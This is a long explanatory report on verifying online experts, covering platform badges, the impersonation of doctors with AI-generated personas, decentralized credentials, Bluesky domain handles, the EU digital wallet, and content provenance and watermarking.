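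In July 2026, Meta also introduced Facebook Verified, a free badge for people who record a video selfie that matches their existing profile photos. In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) object that the user supplies both the selfie and the photos, so Meta checks neither against an independent source. They also found no stated limit on how many accounts one face can verify, and no explanation of how Meta would stop someone using a synthetic face. According to PPC Land, the badge isn't available for Facebook Pages or accounts in the professional mode that creators use. This excludes many fake doctors, as well as real doctors who run such pages.

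The design of such schemes matters more in Britain, where the Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to offer users identity verification and to let adults filter out unverified accounts. Babbs and Stewardson say Facebook Verified would arguably meet much of the regulator's draft guidance, despite its weaknesses. If so, a patient who filters out unverified accounts could still see an invented doctor.

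### Twitter's paid badge and the EU fine

Twitter introduced badges in 2009 after a rise in impostor accounts. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and on 9 November it began selling the badge to anyone for $8 a month, without an identity check. Impostors with badges appeared almost immediately. One posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free.

Twitter paused sales after two days. When it resumed them in December, buyers needed a working phone number and an account that had been active for 30 days. Powers and colleagues note that people verified under the old rules kept their badges until April 2023, and that their posts looked the same as those of paying users. For several months, a reader had to open a profile to find out whether Twitter had ever checked the person's identity. From January 2023 Twitter also gave priority to posts from badge holders,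 so an impostor who paid could look more official and reach more people.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not require platforms to verify their users, as UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, points out. But platforms must not suggest that they have verified someone when they have not. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first penalty under the law. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. The fine also covered two other breaches, which concerned X's advertising records and researchers' access to its data. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, a legal blog post, attributes €45 million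 of the fine to consumer protection, the part that covers the badge.

In response, X now calls badge holders in Europe "Premium" instead of "verified". X says on its help page that the tick doesn't mean it has checked anyone's ID, and adds, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that this change was enough to make the badge comply with EU rules. The remedies that the European Commission accepted in July 2026 covered the other two breaches, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

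X and Musk were among those who challenged the fine in three separate cases filed on 16 February 2026, according to heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department applied to support X and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine. The EU's General Court had not ruled by then.

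The new wording is more accurate, but it helps only people who read it. Someone scrolling past a post still sees the same blue tick, which for more than a decade meant that Twitter had checked the account.

### Instagram's fake doctors

Meta says it checks subscribers' identities, which should make its badge better evidence than X's. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram*, a July 2026 study, tracked 25 accounts that called themselves "doctor" or "dr." but showed AI-generated people. Three had Meta's badge, and those three had over 800,000 followers.

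The 25 accounts had a combined total of more than 3.6 million followers and 397 million views. About an eighth of those views came from one video, in which "doctor" Huang claimed that coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice would dissolve kidney stones in three days. Another account, Felipe Nutrition, listed "cardiology" in its profile and had over 650,000 followers. Sixteen accounts sold products with supposed health benefits, and five promoted the same powdered drink, Yerba Magic.

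Maldita.es does not explain how the three accounts got their badges. Someone may have passed the check under another name and then renamed the account, or sold it to someone who renamed it. Eleven of the 25 accounts had changed names at least once, although 24 were less than a year old. "Dr. Marlon Campbell" had changed names three times since January. The account first posted videos of a lemon in a white coat, then of a doctor with Asian features, and later of an African American doctor.

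Social Media Today described a wave of fake Meta pages that scammers ran on Facebook in 2023. Most were established verified accounts that had been renamed within the previous week. X now removes the badge when a user changes their name or photo, and restores it after a review. Such a rule would make an old badge less useful to someone who takes over the account, but it would not stop an impostor who buys a badge under the false name.

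Meta told Maldita.es in August that it was investigating the accounts and had acted against some of them. Maldita.es had published a separate study of 25 verified Instagram accounts that used AI-generated people to sell supplements on Amazon. These accounts had more than 5 million followers in total, according to MLex's *Meta breaches DSA by verifying Instagram accounts made by AI, campaigners say* (2026). One of them showed a Siberian healer called Baba Matryona, who offered a cure for high blood pressure (Maldita.es, 2026).

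The second study shows that Meta's checks failed repeatedly, since the accounts had badges and no identity document could match a person who doesn't exist. It can't show how often fake accounts have badges, because Maldita.es picked these accounts for their badges.

### How much a badge should change a patient's mind

Suppose a patient thinks there is an even chance that a doctor on Instagram is real, then notices a badge. How much more confident should the patient be? That depends on how common badges are among real doctors and among fakes:

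odds after seeing the badge = odds before × (share of real doctors with a badge ÷ share of fakes with a badge)

In the first Maldita.es study, 3 of 25 fakes (12%) had a badge. The study did not cover real doctors, but if 30% of them have one, a badge multiplies the odds that a doctor is real by 30 ÷ 12, or 2.5. Even odds would become 2.5 to 1, or about a 71% chance that the doctor is real.

A missing badge is much weaker evidence. On the same assumption, 70% of real doctors and 88% of fakes have no badge. Dividing 70 by 88 gives about 0.8, so the chance that the doctor is real falls only from 50% to 44%. The table shows how these results change with the assumed share of real doctors who have a badge.

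| Real doctors with a badge (assumed) | Chance of being real, with a badge | Chance of being real, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 52% |
| 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 71% | 44% |
| 60% | 83% | 31% |
| 95% | 89% | 5% |

If only 5% of real doctors had badges and impostors had them more often, a badge would be a reason for suspicion. This could happen if most doctors saw no need to pay for one while people selling supplements bought one as a business expense.

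The 12% figure is also uncertain. The 25 accounts were not a random sample of fake doctors, and fakes with large audiences or badges may have been easier to notice. Even if the sample had been random, with three badges among 25 accounts the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 31%. If 30% of real doctors have a badge, the chance that a badge holder is real could then be anywhere from 92% down to 49%.

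Even odds may be too generous a starting point. In the South Korean survey of YouTube health videos, fake experts outnumbered real ones four to one. That is a different platform, but if the same ratio held, a patient would start with a 20% chance that any given doctor was real. A badge that multiplied the odds by 2.5 would raise this to only 38%.

### Impostors without badges

The last row of the table may be closer to the situation of large companies. If nearly every genuine company account had a badge, customers could safely ignore any account without one. Many impostors seem to have no badge. *The Imitation Game* (Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 search of X, Instagram, Telegram and YouTube that found 349,411 accounts whose usernames imitated those of major brands, often by adding a word such as "support" or "help".

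A similar username does not prove fraud, so the researchers looked more closely at 50 of the older X accounts. X had already blocked 13, and six had closed or changed their usernames. Of the remaining 31, nine had never posted, and the other 22 all showed signs of abuse.

Acharya and colleagues call badges counterproductive because impostors have obtained them. They can't test this with their data, since they assumed that verified accounts were genuine and removed all 8,415 before counting. They did so because nobody had measured how many scam accounts had badges.

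Maldita.es' *Verified scams* (2026) traced 67,000 fraudulent adverts to accounts with Meta's badge. Some impersonated celebrities, although Meta required an official photo ID for the badge. The investigation confirms that scammers use badges on a large scale, but the number of adverts can't be used to work out what share of scammers have one, because a single account can run thousands of adverts.

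### What users think a badge means

The effect of a badge depends largely on what people assume it means, since few will calculate odds while scrolling. In 2023, Powers and colleagues showed 1,600 American adults two invented posts that contradicted each other, one with a badge and one without. Some participants saw police accounts disagree about a bomb threat. Others saw two doctors disagree about whether coffee was linked to a fictional disease.

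Overall, 44% of participants thought the account with the badge was more likely to be right, and 24% favoured the one without it. The rest thought either could be right. The researchers chose at random which account had the badge, so the gap of 20 percentage points is good evidence that the badge itself influenced people.

The badge had less influence in the doctors' case than in the police case. That is sensible, because a badge is useful for choosing between two accounts with the same name but can't settle a medical disagreement. Both police accounts claimed to be the same department, so at least one had to be an impostor, whereas both doctors could have been genuine.

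The participants then described in their own words what a badge meant on Facebook or Twitter. Of those asked about Facebook, 54% said it confirmed identity, which was broadly correct. Of those asked about Twitter, 25% said the same, although Twitter had stopped checking identity months earlier. Fewer than 4% said a badge meant the account was a reliable source of information. More people may act on that belief than state it, given how many favoured the badge holder's post.

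An earlier survey of 299 adults by Xiao and colleagues found that most still assumed Twitter checked identities, so public understanding had probably improved by 2023. But people seemed to learn mainly from news coverage. More than half of those asked about Twitter mentioned payment, compared with 10% of those asked about Facebook, which had also started to charge but received less attention. Meta has since changed its badges again, and public understanding may well be out of date.

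People found badges more persuasive after reading that the rules for getting one were stricter. When the researchers described a policy that required a government ID, 78% favoured the badge holder's post, compared with 72% when the policy required only a phone number or email address. Whether users had to pay for a badge made no significant difference to which post participants believed, though many disliked the idea of paying. The experiment used only text posts, so a badge might have more or less influence beside a video of a doctor talking.

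### Checking the licence

Sixty-two participants in the survey wanted platforms to check professional credentials, such as a doctor's hospital post. YouTube already does this for some doctors. In October 2022 it began letting licensed health professionals in the United States apply for a label that appears under their videos, and it later extended this to some other countries. Applicants must prove they hold a licence, follow standards for sharing health information and have a minimum audience.

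Unlike an ordinary badge, this label is evidence about the speaker's qualification, and it could be strong evidence even if few doctors had it. If 10% of real doctors and one in 1,000 fakes had the label, a patient who initially thought a doctor was equally likely to be real or fake could be 99% sure that a labelled doctor was real. For a doctor without the label, the chance of being real would fall only to 47%, because 90% of real doctors wouldn't have it either.

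This helps to explain how more than 1,000 channels of mostly invented doctors could flourish on a platform that labels real doctors. The channels' makers could simply skip the licence check. Viewers would have had to notice that the label was missing and know that its absence mattered.

The check must also confirm that the applicant is the person named on the licence. Medical registers are often public, so an impostor can easily find a real doctor's name and number. A platform could compare an identity document with the register or contact the doctor through their hospital, which would avoid the mistake that AI conferences made with their reviewers.

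Bluesky, a social network that already let organisations use their web domains as account names, introduced a different system in April 2025. Bluesky gives badges to some accounts itself and appoints "trusted verifiers" that can give badges to others. The New York Times, for example, can verify its own journalists. Users can tap a badge to see who issued it.

The same system could let a hospital or medical college vouch for its doctors, and a hospital knows its staff better than a social network does. But users have to tap the badge to learn whether a newspaper or a hospital issued it. Someone who sees only the tick might assume a health journalist is a doctor. Bluesky also has to choose its verifiers carefully, because a careless one could give badges to many impostors.

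Verification is voluntary for professionals on YouTube and Bluesky, but China requires proof of qualifications for some subjects. In June 2022, its broadcasting regulator and culture ministry issued a code of conduct requiring live-streamers who discuss medicine, law, finance or education in depth to hold a relevant qualification and report it to the platform, which must check it. In July 2023, China's internet regulator told platforms to verify independent accounts in similar fields and display their credentials. News outlets reported in October 2025 that a new law required influencers to prove their qualifications, but these earlier rules already contained much of what they described.

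A missing credential is more informative when displaying one is mandatory. If every real doctor who gives advice online must display a licence, viewers have good reason to distrust anyone who gives medical advice without one. This works only if platforms enforce the rule. There is no good public evidence on whether China's requirement has reduced the number of fake doctors.

A rule based on subject matter can also silence people who have something useful to say but no medical qualification, such as a patient who describes living with diabetes or a journalist who investigates a dangerous drug. Such a rule gives the authorities considerable power over who can criticise official health policy.

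Platforms could instead require proof only from accounts that present themselves as doctors. Maldita.es suggests taking special care with usernames that include "doctor" or "dr." and with avatars in white coats or stethoscopes. All 25 accounts in its study used the title, so software could have found them without detecting AI. People with doctorates in other subjects would need a way to explain their title. Some sellers would switch to posing as grandmothers and healers, who already attract larger audiences on Facebook, but those personas would not carry a doctor's authority.

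Even a perfect licence check on every account would not stop all impersonation of experts, because a badge doesn't verify the people who appear in an account's videos. David Taylor-Robinson had no TikTok account to verify, and the account that posted altered footage of him used neither his name nor a doctor's title. Its owner could have passed an identity check under their own name before posting the footage.

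## Decentralized identity and portable credentials

A doctor who proves her licence to YouTube gets a label only on YouTube. If she also posts on TikTok, she has to prove it again to TikTok, and viewers have to trust that each company checked properly. Under a decentralized system, the medical council would sign a digital statement that she is licensed, and she could show it on any site whose software can read it.

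### Keys, identifiers and signatures

The system starts with a key pair, two large numbers that software creates together. The doctor keeps the private key secret, usually on her phone, and publishes the public key. Her software uses the private key to compute a number called a signature from each message she sends. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. Changing one letter of the message makes the test fail. There is no practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

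The doctor also needs an identifier that stays the same if she loses her phone and has to change her keys. A decentralized identifier (DID) is a string of characters that points to a small public document listing its holder's current public keys. She can replace the keys in the document and keep the identifier.

Every user of the social network Bluesky has an identity document. Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, explain that it records the user's account name and the server that stores their posts, so people can move to another server without losing their followers. The researchers downloaded 5,077,159 of these documents from a directory that Bluesky operates and found only six users who hosted their own. Bluesky also manages users' keys by default. Almost everyone therefore still depends on one company, although the design lets them leave.

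A DID shows that any change in who controls an account was legitimate, but not who controls it, so a propagandist's identifier can be as valid as a doctor's. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) reports that a Russian state-sponsored propaganda network began registering accounts in November 2026 on open servers that use Bluesky's protocol.

Readers have to rely on a third party for facts about the person behind a decentralized identifier (DID). This third party, called the issuer, could be a medical council. It signs a verifiable credential, which is a statement about the DID's holder. The holder keeps the credential in a wallet, usually a phone app, and presents it to a verifier, such as an employer, a platform or a reader's own app. The issuer can revoke, or cancel, the credential before it expires. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards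 body, has published standards for both DIDs and verifiable credentials.

### One licence, step by step

Suppose a cardiologist, Dr Rao, asks her medical council for a credential. The council checks her passport, then sends her wallet a random number to sign. A correct signature proves that she controls the key behind her decentralized identifier (DID). The council then issues the credential, a signed statement that the holder of this DID is Dr Rao, whom it has licensed to practise until 31 December 2027. It also assigns the credential position 48,213 in its revocation list.

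Rao attaches the credential to her social media account. Anyone could copy it to another account, so she also uses her key to sign a statement that names her account. When a reader opens her profile, the reader's app makes five checks.

| What the app checks | Whom the check catches |
|---|---|
| The council's signature fits the statement | Someone who altered the name or the dates |
| The council is on the app's list of trusted issuers | Someone who set up a fake medical council |
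| Rao's key has signed for this account | Someone who copied her credential to another account |
| The expiry date has not passed | A former doctor with an old credential |
| Position 48,213 in the revocation list contains a 0 | A doctor whose licence ended early |

If everything is in order, the app displays a line such as "Licensed doctor, confirmed by the medical council".

In June 2027 Rao forgets to pay her annual fee and her licence lapses. The council can't delete the credential from her phone, and its signature on the statement is still valid, so it changes position 48,213 on its status list from 0 to 1 and signs the new list. The line disappears from Rao's profile the next time the app downloads the list. If the app does that once a day, she could appear licensed for up to a day too long. If the council doesn't update the list, she could appear licensed until the end of December.

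The app downloads the whole list and looks up Rao's position itself, so the council doesn't learn whose profile the reader opened. The W3C standard requires a list to have at least 131,072 positions. At one bit each, they take up 16 kilobytes, much less than a typical photograph.

The credential is good evidence of Rao's qualification. It also helps establish who is speaking, because the council has identified the person who controls the account. An invented doctor could not get a credential unless the council made a mistake, and a licence number copied from a public register would be useless without the key.

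Rao's credential can tie her to posts on her own account, but if a stranger uploads a deepfake of her selling capsules to TikTok, the app has no credential to check. The missing credential doesn't prove that the video is fake, because broadcasters and conference organisers also upload genuine footage of doctors. Signing the media file itself is a separate technique.

### Domain names on Bluesky

Since 2023, Bluesky has let people use a web domain as their account name, or handle, though it has no medical credentials of this kind. Only someone who controls the domain or its website can set this up, because the account's decentralized identifier (DID) must appear in the domain's settings or in a file on the website. The DID's document must also list the domain.

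A hospital could use this as a simple credential by giving Rao a handle that ends in its own domain and deleting the link when she leaves. According to the blogger giovanh, who defends the system, Bluesky then changes the account back to an ordinary bsky.social handle, and the user keeps their posts and followers. US senators already use handles that end in senate.gov. But MIT Technology Review's *Bluesky has an impersonator problem* (2024) points out that a domain verifies only a connection to a website, not a person's identity. That connection is enough if the reader knows who owns the domain, as with senate.gov, but it is much less useful for a personal domain, which anyone can buy.

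The system came under pressure in late 2024, when millions of people moved from X to Bluesky. That November, Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech searched by hand for duplicates of prominent accounts, and Indicator published the results. Of the 500 most followed accounts, 305 represented named individuals, and at least 74 of those had a duplicate. Among the 100 most followed individuals, 44 had one. Mantzarlis could not always tell whether the larger account was genuine, so he called the copies "doppelgängers" rather than impostors. Only 16% of those he reviewed had an impersonation label.

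The median duplicate had only 90 followers, but that put it in the top 5% of Bluesky accounts at the time. Small accounts can still do harm through private messages. An impersonator of the technology critic Paris Marx copied weeks of his posts before asking MIT Technology Review's reporter, "How are your trades going?" Marx said such impersonators blocked him as soon as they created their accounts, so he did not see the accounts at first.

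A custom domain sometimes made the impostor look more official than the real person. The media analyst Kat Abughazaleh used the handle katmabu.bsky.social, and an impostor registered katmabu.com and used it as a handle. A reader who took a custom domain as a sign of verification would have picked the wrong account.

In December 2024, someone bought a domain in the name of Conor Sen, a Bloomberg columnist, and tried to sell it to him. Tedium's *Stupidest Drama Ever* (2024) describes how an account posing as the entrepreneur Sam Parr then advised Sen to pay $10,000 to $25,000 to protect his identity. When the real Parr appeared, Bluesky's moderators blocked him instead of the impersonator. The same person seemed to be impersonating at least five other writers and business figures or buying their domains. US law has banned this kind of domain buying since 1999, but suing can be expensive.

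Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Operation Overload*, studied a network that promoted right-wing German politics in early 2025 by stealing the identities of moderately well-known people, including university staff. Its operators picked people who used X but had not joined Bluesky. A credential would not have helped readers compare real and fake Bluesky accounts, because the people impersonated had no real account there.

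### Few accounts use a domain

In March 2024, Balduf and colleagues found that 98.9% of Bluesky handles ended in bsky.social, which left about 57,000 others. Bluesky (2025) counted more than 270,000 accounts with domain handles by April 2025, and Bluesky (2026) reported over 309,000 in its transparency report for 2025. Bluesky itself grew faster and had 41.41 million users at the end of 2025. The share with a domain handle therefore seems to have fallen from about 1.1% to 0.7%, though Bluesky may count domains slightly differently from Balduf and colleagues.

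Universities have made little use of Bluesky's domain handles. *Bluesky handles directory*, an undated count by mackuba, lists 96,426 handles ending in .com but only 236 ending in .edu, the ending for American universities. Academics may use personal domains or live in countries with other endings, but very few American universities can be giving handles to many of their staff.

Setting up a domain takes some technical knowledge, and in 2024 it also carried a risk. heise online's *Bluesky* notes that the user's old bsky.social name became free, so an impostor could take it. Bluesky later began reserving the old name, according to DomainGang's *Bluesky app updates its domain-friendly process*. Mastodon, another decentralized network, has an easier method. A user links to their Mastodon profile from a web page they control, and Mastodon displays that page's address with a green tick. A hospital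 could do this for a doctor by adding one line to her staff page.

Since the 2024 search, Bluesky has also tightened its impersonation rules and quadrupled its moderation team. In April 2025, it added badges, partly because too few prominent accounts had adopted domains, as *ATmosphere Report* explains. By the end of 2025, 4,327 accounts had a badge.

None of this shows whether impersonation has become less common. Bluesky received 14,680 reports of impersonation in 2025, but it changed its reporting categories during the year and sorted the earlier reports only roughly. It also does not say how many reports concerned copies of people with domain handles. Repeating Mantzarlis's search would be an easy way to check whether prominent people have fewer duplicates now, but it could not show which change was responsible.

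### ORCID records

Researchers already have something close to a portable credential in ORCID's trust markers, the entries that a university or other organisation has confirmed. Researchers can also add a job themselves, but each entry shows who added it. A university that added a job can enter an end date when the researcher leaves.

This is simpler than Dr Rao's credential because nobody needs a wallet. The reader looks at ORCID's website and trusts ORCID to show the entries correctly. Everyone therefore depends on one organisation, though it is a non-profit that no social media company owns.

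A social media account's link to an ORCID record is useful evidence of who runs the account only if the record links back. An impostor who runs a fake channel in an astronomer's name can link to the astronomer's genuine ORCID record, and a viewer who follows the link will find a real career. Researchers can add links to their channels to their own records, but viewers have to know to look for them. ORCID is also of limited use for most doctors, because it records research and not licences to treat patients.

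### The EU's digital wallet

The European Union plans to provide digital identity wallets to its residents on a much larger scale. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one such wallet, an app in which people can store official documents and prove facts about themselves. According to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), states have 24 months from when the first detailed rules came into force. That makes the deadline 24 December 2026.

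Most of the 27 EU states will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three had delivered a wallet by mid-September. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the wallet company iGrant.io, also counted three in late October, with eight countries in public trials and 22 in closed ones, though its totals include countries outside the EU. Denmark's app could confirm age and identity but did not yet offer everything the EU requires. Germany had scheduled its launch for 2 January 2027.

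Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, was more pessimistic on 2 December. He said that practically no country will meet the deadline and that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the three existing wallets can be downloaded but are not yet fully certified.

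Ozols said the wallet could hold identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records. Even with a finished wallet, a doctor's name would carry a verification mark only if a medical authority issued licences in a suitable form and a platform decided to display them. The EU's rules allow for electronic proof of professional licences and require the largest platforms to accept the wallet for logging in if a user chooses. Neither rule requires a platform to tell readers that a self-described "cardiologist" has shown no proof. Viewers in Europe would also still see doctors from countries that have no such wallet.

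### Proving that someone is a person

Some researchers and companies want a more basic check, called proof of personhood, that a human being is behind an account and does not control hundreds of others. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that nobody enrols twice. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which a government or another body could issue. Each issuer would give a person only one, and the holder could use a different pseudonym on each site, so that sites could not track the holder by comparing records.

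Limiting each credential to one account could make fake experts more expensive to produce in bulk. Of the accounts that Maldita.es found on Facebook, 11 appeared to have the same owner, who would have needed ten other people's credentials under such a limit. The owner could have bought or rented them, but that would have cost money and involved people who might reveal the scheme.

Proof of personhood answers none of the three questions about an expert's message. The people who invented "Dr Elizabeth Hartman" were human and could have passed the test. A strict limit would also inconvenience honest users, such as a doctor who keeps separate professional and private accounts.

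### Objections and replies

No published trial appears to have measured whether domain names, ORCID entries, digital wallets or proof of personhood reduce impersonation of experts. Arguments about them therefore depend on how the systems work and on experience from platforms such as Bluesky.

One objection is that few readers will check. Gizmodo's *Bluesky launches user verification after initial skepticism of checkmarks* reports that domain names confused ordinary users, who had learned from other sites to look for a blue tick. giovanh replies that a domain is visible in every post and that reading one is "basic literacy". This is a fair answer for senate.gov, but nothing in the name katmabu.com shows who bought it. A better reply is that the reader's app can do the checking, as it did for Dr Rao, and display the result in plain words, though the reader would still have to notice it.

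Low uptake is a harder problem. As with YouTube's health label, a missing credential is little evidence that a doctor is fake while most real doctors have none, so a fake doctor could go without one. Medical councils could raise uptake by issuing a credential to every doctor with the annual licence, so that nobody had to apply.

Critics also point out that signatures do not remove the need for trust. Anyone can create a key pair, call themselves the International Council of Heart Specialists and sign credentials that pass verification. Somebody has to decide which issuers an app accepts, and that gives them much the same power as a platform that awards badges, although different apps can keep different lists. Such a list is manageable for doctors because most countries have one or a few medical regulators, the United States has about 70 state boards, and their names are public. It would be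 much harder to agree on who may vouch for a nutritionist or an expert on artificial intelligence.

A trustworthy issuer can't prevent someone from later stealing the account. According to The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), Russian operators hijacked hundreds of genuine Bluesky accounts, including those of professors and journalists, and posted fake news from them. On a network that manages its users' keys, a hijacker who logs in as a professor can publish posts with valid signatures. Keeping the key on the professor's phone would make this harder, because the thief would need the phone as well as the password. But a professor who lost the phone would need a reliable way to recover the account, and thieves would try to exploit that too.

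People without institutions, such as retired surgeons and independent researchers, may be left out. The usual reply is that credentials are optional and that many kinds of issuer are possible, including professional societies and colleagues. People can also use a personal domain, which costs little and which readers may know well after a few years. However, an optional credential can become compulsory in practice if platforms recommend verified accounts and hide the rest. As with badges, the risk is smaller if apps ask for proof only from users who claim to be doctors.

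The remaining objection is privacy. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups think the EU wallet's safeguards are not ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track. One technical reason is that if a wallet shows two websites the same signature, they can match their records and work out that the same person visited both, even if the wallet confirms that she is a doctor without revealing her date of birth. Wallets can avoid this by using a fresh copy of the credential each time or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a valid signature exists without revealing it.

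Dr Rao has less privacy to lose than most people, because she posts under her own name and her licence is already on a public register. The same techniques could be more valuable to a doctor who wants to criticise her hospital anonymously. She could prove she holds a medical council licence without revealing who she is. Readers would have to decide whether it was enough to know her qualification but not her name.

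## Content provenance and AI labels

A viewer who finds a video of Dr Rao on a stranger's account needs evidence in the file itself, because her credential can't help them judge it. Content provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it changed. The main open standard for it is Content Credentials, which is overseen by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The group's members include camera makers, news organisations and several companies whose AI tools can produce fake videos of doctors.

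### How a file gets its credentials

Suppose Rao's hospital films her explaining how statins work and wants viewers to be able to check that they are watching the original. The hospital's editing software first writes statements, which the standard calls assertions, about the file. These might give the camera model, the date and the fact that someone trimmed the ending.

The software then computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data in the video. Changing one frame would produce a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to make a second video with the same hash. The software adds the hash to the record, alongside the assertions. This binds the record to the video, so a scammer can't move the record to a deepfake of Rao selling capsules.

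Next, the software signs the record with a private key and adds a certificate from an outside organisation confirming whose key it is. As with Rao's licence, the viewer's app accepts only certificates from issuers on its trusted list.

When somebody opens the video, the app recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer. If these checks pass, nobody has changed the video since the hospital signed it. The assertions could still be false. A supplement company with a valid certificate could sign an advert featuring an invented endocrinologist and assert that a camera filmed her.

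The signer is usually the company that made the camera or software, not the person on screen. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found the words "Issued by OpenAI" in the credentials of a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video app. A separate extension to the standard lets people and organisations add their own names. News publishers already have a shared list of verified signers, and health authorities could keep a similar one for hospitals.

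### What happens when the file changes

| What happens to the hospital's video | What the viewer's app finds |
|---|---|
| The hospital adds subtitles with software that supports the standard | A new signed record that lists the change and includes the old record |
| A scammer replaces the soundtrack and leaves the record in place | A hash that does not match |
| A scammer replaces the soundtrack and deletes the record | No record |
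| A platform compresses the video and drops the record | No record |
| A viewer films the screen with an ordinary phone | No record |
| A viewer films the screen with a camera that signs its recordings | A valid record of a new recording |

A scammer has good reason to delete the record, because a missing record doesn't look suspicious the way a mismatched hash does. The last row is more worrying because someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake, and the camera would correctly certify that it had recorded the scene in front of it.

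Signing equipment can also fail. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack found that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The camera can combine two exposures into one photograph, and Horshack used an unsigned file from elsewhere as one of them. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so honest owners lost the service too.

### Watermarks

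A watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself, so it remains when a platform removes the attached record. Some watermarks are visible, such as the logo on clips from the Sora app. The Washington Post reports that services for removing this logo soon appeared online.

An invisible watermark depends on many tiny changes. In a simplified version, the software uses a secret key to divide a picture's million pixels at random into two equal groups. It makes one group brighter by one unit and the other darker by one unit, which nobody can see. In an unmarked picture the average brightness of the two groups would be almost the same. If brightness varies between pixels with a standard deviation of 50, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.1:

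50 × √(1/500,000 + 1/500,000) = 0.1

The watermark produces a difference of 2, which is 20 times the typical chance difference. Cropping the picture to a tenth of its size raises the typical chance difference to about 0.3, but 2 still stands out if the detector can determine where in the original picture the remaining part came from. Commercial systems such as Google's SynthID use trained neural networks and withstand this kind of damage better.

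Watermarks hold much less information than a signed record, and an impostor may be able to destroy one by having another AI model redraw every frame. People also need the right detector to read a watermark. In October 2025, according to The Washington Post, neither OpenAI nor Google let the public use its detector.

The two techniques work well together. A watermark can contain a reference number, which an app can use to find a stored copy of the signed record after a platform has stripped the original.

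### Marking fakes and signing genuine videos

An analysis for the California Legislature sums up the state's rules as making AI companies disclose that their output is "fake" and camera makers disclose that their recordings are "real". Both can use the same technology but rely on different people to cooperate.

Marking fakes works only if the impostor uses a tool that adds a mark. The Washington Post found that a version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor Content Credentials. An impostor can also download a free model and delete the code that adds a watermark. Many of Kilo's adverts used stock photographs, which contained nothing for an AI company to mark.

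The hospital can sign genuine videos without the impostor's cooperation, and it has a good reason to. Its signature on a video is strong evidence that Rao really said what she appears to say in it.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a video is fake while most genuine videos have no signature either. If 1% of genuine videos of doctors reach the viewer with a valid signature and no fakes do, finding no signature lowers the chance that a video is real from 50% to only 49.7%. If 90% of genuine videos had one, the chance would fall to 9%, but platforms would first have to stop removing the provenance records.

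For now, signed originals would probably help investigators more than viewers. The makers of the David Taylor-Robinson videos altered footage from a public conference. If the organisers had published a signed recording, a fact-checker could have compared it with the videos and shown TikTok which words were new. Jonathan Shaw could have used a signed interview in the same way if a regulator had questioned him, although it could not prove that he had never recorded a different interview.

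### What platforms do with the marks

The experts surveyed by Loth and colleagues preferred provenance standards to detection software, but one called coordination "a massive challenge". Tests of the large platforms support that view.

The Washington Post uploaded its Sora clip to eight platforms. All eight removed the Content Credentials, and only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", appeared in the description, which viewers have to open. One clip is a very small test, but the removal of credentials by all eight platforms suggests that this is standard practice.

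In a larger audit in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled only videos from its own in-app tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes keep the information for internal use.

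Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, analysed why the results varied so much.

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 | Whose files the platform labelled |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
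| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, none from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some from Meta |

OpenAI and Google both attach Content Credentials but follow different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta writes a simpler note into the ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn doesn't check. Instagram seems to read that note and ignore Content Credentials, although its owner, Meta, sits on the steering committee of the group that runs the standard. The IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of record, which would be an easy improvement.

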